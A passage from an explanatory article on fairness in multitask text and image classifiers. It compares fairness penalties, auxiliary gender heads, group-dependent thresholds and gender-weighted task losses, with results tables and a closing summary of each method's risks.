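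It's also unclear what transfers between the tasks. For tweet sentiment, where the groups are dialects, ε was 0.33 without a penalty. It fell to 0.28 with a penalty on hate speech by targeted race, and to 0.23 with a penalty on reviews by gender and age. If the encoder had learned to treat racial groups alike, the hate speech penalty should have worked better. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the fairness loss partly regularizes the network, which would explain why the choice of attribute mattered so little. The tasks also had to be trained together. When Aguirre and Dredze trained on the fairness task first and the target task afterwards, ε on HateXplain fell only from the original 1.58 to 1.42.

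### Penalties that overfit, and penalties that teach gender

A fairness penalty calculated on training data can fall to zero without making the classifier fair. A large network may eventually label every training post correctly, which leaves no gap between groups for the penalty to correct. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed this problem on tabular data in *OxonFair*, using Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit. A decision tree predicting income had no gap in true positive rate on its training data but a gap of 8.8 points on test data. Their own method, which sets a separate threshold for each group on validation data, had a test gap of 1.1 points at the same accuracy of 81%. For a model predicting complications after heart attacks, the test gap was 11.8 points with Fairlearn and 2.9 with their method, but accuracy fell from 89% to 87%.

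A fairness penalty can also make a network encode the attribute more strongly. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) used photos of celebrities, not text. Its penalty was the squared difference between the two groups' average scores, which pushes the network towards demographic parity. For each of 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute, such as "smiling" and "young", the researchers trained networks with 12 strengths of the penalty and probed the last layer for the protected attribute. In 71 of the 72 pairs, stronger penalties went with more accurate probes. When the task was to predict which faces people had labeled attractive, the gender probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

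A network can only equalise flag rates between groups with different base rates by applying different standards to them, and to do that it has to tell them apart. So a company that adds a fairness loss to avoid training a gender head may get an encoder that reveals gender just as well. Lohaus and colleagues studied only demographic parity. A penalty on unequal error rates, like the one Aguirre and Dredze use, doesn't require different standards in the same way, so its effect on encoding may be smaller.

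### Using the gender head's guess

Lohaus and colleagues then did openly what the penalised networks had done implicitly. They trained a main head f and a gender head g together on one encoder, exactly as with an auxiliary target, and combined their outputs:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ g(x) + a₂

They used validation data to choose the most accurate combination of a₁ and a₂ that kept the demographic parity gap within a limit. Suppose g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and a₁ is −0.5. If f gives a man's post and a woman's post the same score of +0.3, the score of the woman's post falls to −0.2, and the classifier flags only the man's post. Because both heads are linear, the engineers can combine their weights into a single head.

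On the photos, this matched the fairness penalty's trade-off between accuracy and parity with one training run instead of twelve. Delaney and colleagues extended it to any criterion that depends on true and false positives and negatives, including equalized odds. Their toolkit also handles text classifiers.

This correction should work less well on text. The gender head in the photo experiments was about 98% accurate, while Elazar and Goldberg's dedicated gender classifier reached only 67.7% on single tweets. Suppose g averages 0.60 for women's posts and 0.45 for men's. To lower women's average score by 0.5 relative to men's, a₁ would have to be about −3.3. A woman's post with g = 0.9 would then lose 3.0 and one with g = 0.3 only 1.0, so the correction would go mostly to women who write like other women.

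An older method, from *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2018), also guesses a person's group, but uses the guess to choose between models. It first trains a random forest to predict gender or race from the other data. It then trains a linear model for each group, together with a shared model that keeps the group models from becoming too different. A constraint requires the average score of the positive cases, the negative cases, or both to be the same in every group. Each new person gets the model for the group that the random forest predicts.

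They used two tabular datasets, the Adult census records and the COMPAS court records. The table shows their results for gender. The gap is the average of the gaps in the true positive and true negative rates.

| Model, with fairness constraint | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model that doesn't use gender | 82.0% | 0.06 | 75.7% | 0.03 |
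| A model for each gender, using true gender | 88.3% | 0.03 | 82.1% | 0.06 |
| A model for each gender, using predicted gender | 87.6% | 0.01 | 81.3% | 0.01 |

Using predicted gender instead of true gender gave almost the same accuracy and smaller gaps. Oneto and colleagues attribute this to wrong guesses being more common near the boundary between a positive and a negative decision. On the Adult data, the guess was right for 87.3% of people overall but only 75.4% of those closest to the boundary. For these people, the choice of model was partly random, which evened out the decisions.

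A text classifier guesses gender much less accurately, so the choice of model would be close to random for most posts. The company would lose most of the accuracy that the separate models offer.

The two teams disagree about the law. Oneto and colleagues argue that predicted gender lets a company treat people equally, because two people with similar data get similar decisions whatever their actual gender. Lohaus and colleagues argue that both their merged head and networks with a parity penalty show disparate treatment, and that this is probably unlawful in many situations in the United States. They identified people the penalised network rejected but would have accepted if they had looked like the other gender. Their argument seems stronger for a hiring model, since Title VII forbids different cut-offs by sex and these methods apply different cut-offs by apparent sex.

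### Weighting tasks by gender

Cheong, Bangar and colleagues (2025), in *U-Fair*, used gender labels to decide how much each task counts. They detected depression from the audio, video and text of clinical interviews. The diagnosis comes from a questionnaire with eight questions, on matters such as sleep, appetite and concentration, and their network has a head for each. Its loss is

L = ½ Σ_s Σ_t (L_t,s / σ²_t,s + ln σ_t,s)

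where s is the gender, t is the question, and the network learns a separate σ for each combination. As with the weights that Hung and colleagues let their network learn, a larger loss gets a smaller weight, so a question that the network answers badly for women counts for less when it trains on women. That makes sense if women's answers to the question are noisy, but if the network simply hasn't learned how women express the symptom, it makes the problem worse.

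The method was tested on two collections of interviews, DAIC-WOZ and the larger E-DAIC. The ratio in the table is the true positive rate for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 is ideal.

| | DAIC-WOZ: F1 | DAIC-WOZ: ratio | E-DAIC: F1 | E-DAIC: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Eight questions, equal weights | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Learned weights per question | 0.29 | 1.70 | 0.27 | 2.31 |
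| Learned weights per question and gender | 0.54 | 1.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Training on the eight questions with equal weights improved F1 on DAIC-WOZ but lowered it on E-DAIC, a drop that Cheong and colleagues describe as negative transfer. On both datasets, this training brought the ratio much closer to 1 without using anyone's gender. Spliethöver and colleagues similarly found that, for offensiveness, more detailed questions about the content helped more than a dialect head.

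Learning weights by gender clearly improved on learning them without gender, but compared with equal weights, it made the ratio worse on DAIC-WOZ and better on E-DAIC, with almost the same F1. It also left a large gap in equalized odds on E-DAIC, where the equalized-odds ratio was 5.00, compared with 0.75 for the single-task model. The claim that the method addressed the initial bias therefore holds only for some criteria.

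Cheong and colleagues also report higher accuracy for the learned weights, 0.80 against 0.70 for equal weights on DAIC-WOZ and 0.90 against 0.58 on E-DAIC. These accuracies don't fit the precision and recall in the same tables, so the F1 scores are a safer guide. On E-DAIC, the figures would be consistent only if about 9% of the participants were depressed, while those for the first two models imply more than 20%.

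### Which use suits which problem

The company can combine some of these methods. For example, Han and colleagues found that balanced training made two removal methods fairer. All of the methods need labeled test posts, because none guarantees a smaller gap on new posts. The table compares them with predicting the attribute as an auxiliary target.

| Use of the labels | Other labels needed | Suits | Main risk |
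|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the attribute as an auxiliary target | Gender for some posts, which need no offensiveness labels | Groups that use different words for the same thing, if the main labels judge both correctly | Stronger shortcuts and more leakage |
| Hide it completely | Gender for some training posts | Vectors that go to outsiders, or groups with similar base rates | Forced errors where base rates differ |
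| Hide it within each outcome | Gender and offensiveness for the same training posts | A shortcut that testing has confirmed, with unequal base rates | A repeat of the work for every new task |
| Balance the training data | Gender and offensiveness for the same training posts | A misleading link between group and label in the training data | A wider gap if the imbalance isn't the cause |
| Add a fairness loss | Both labels for the training posts or a related task, and for the validation posts | One error rate that matters most, and plenty of validation labels | Overfitting and, with a parity penalty, more leakage |
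| Adjust decisions by predicted group | Gender for some training posts, and both labels for the validation posts | An attribute that the model can predict well, where the law allows different thresholds | Disparate treatment, and wrong corrections for atypical people |
| Use the attribute as an input | Gender for every new post | Known group membership that the law allows the company to use | A much wider gap unless the company also balances the data |
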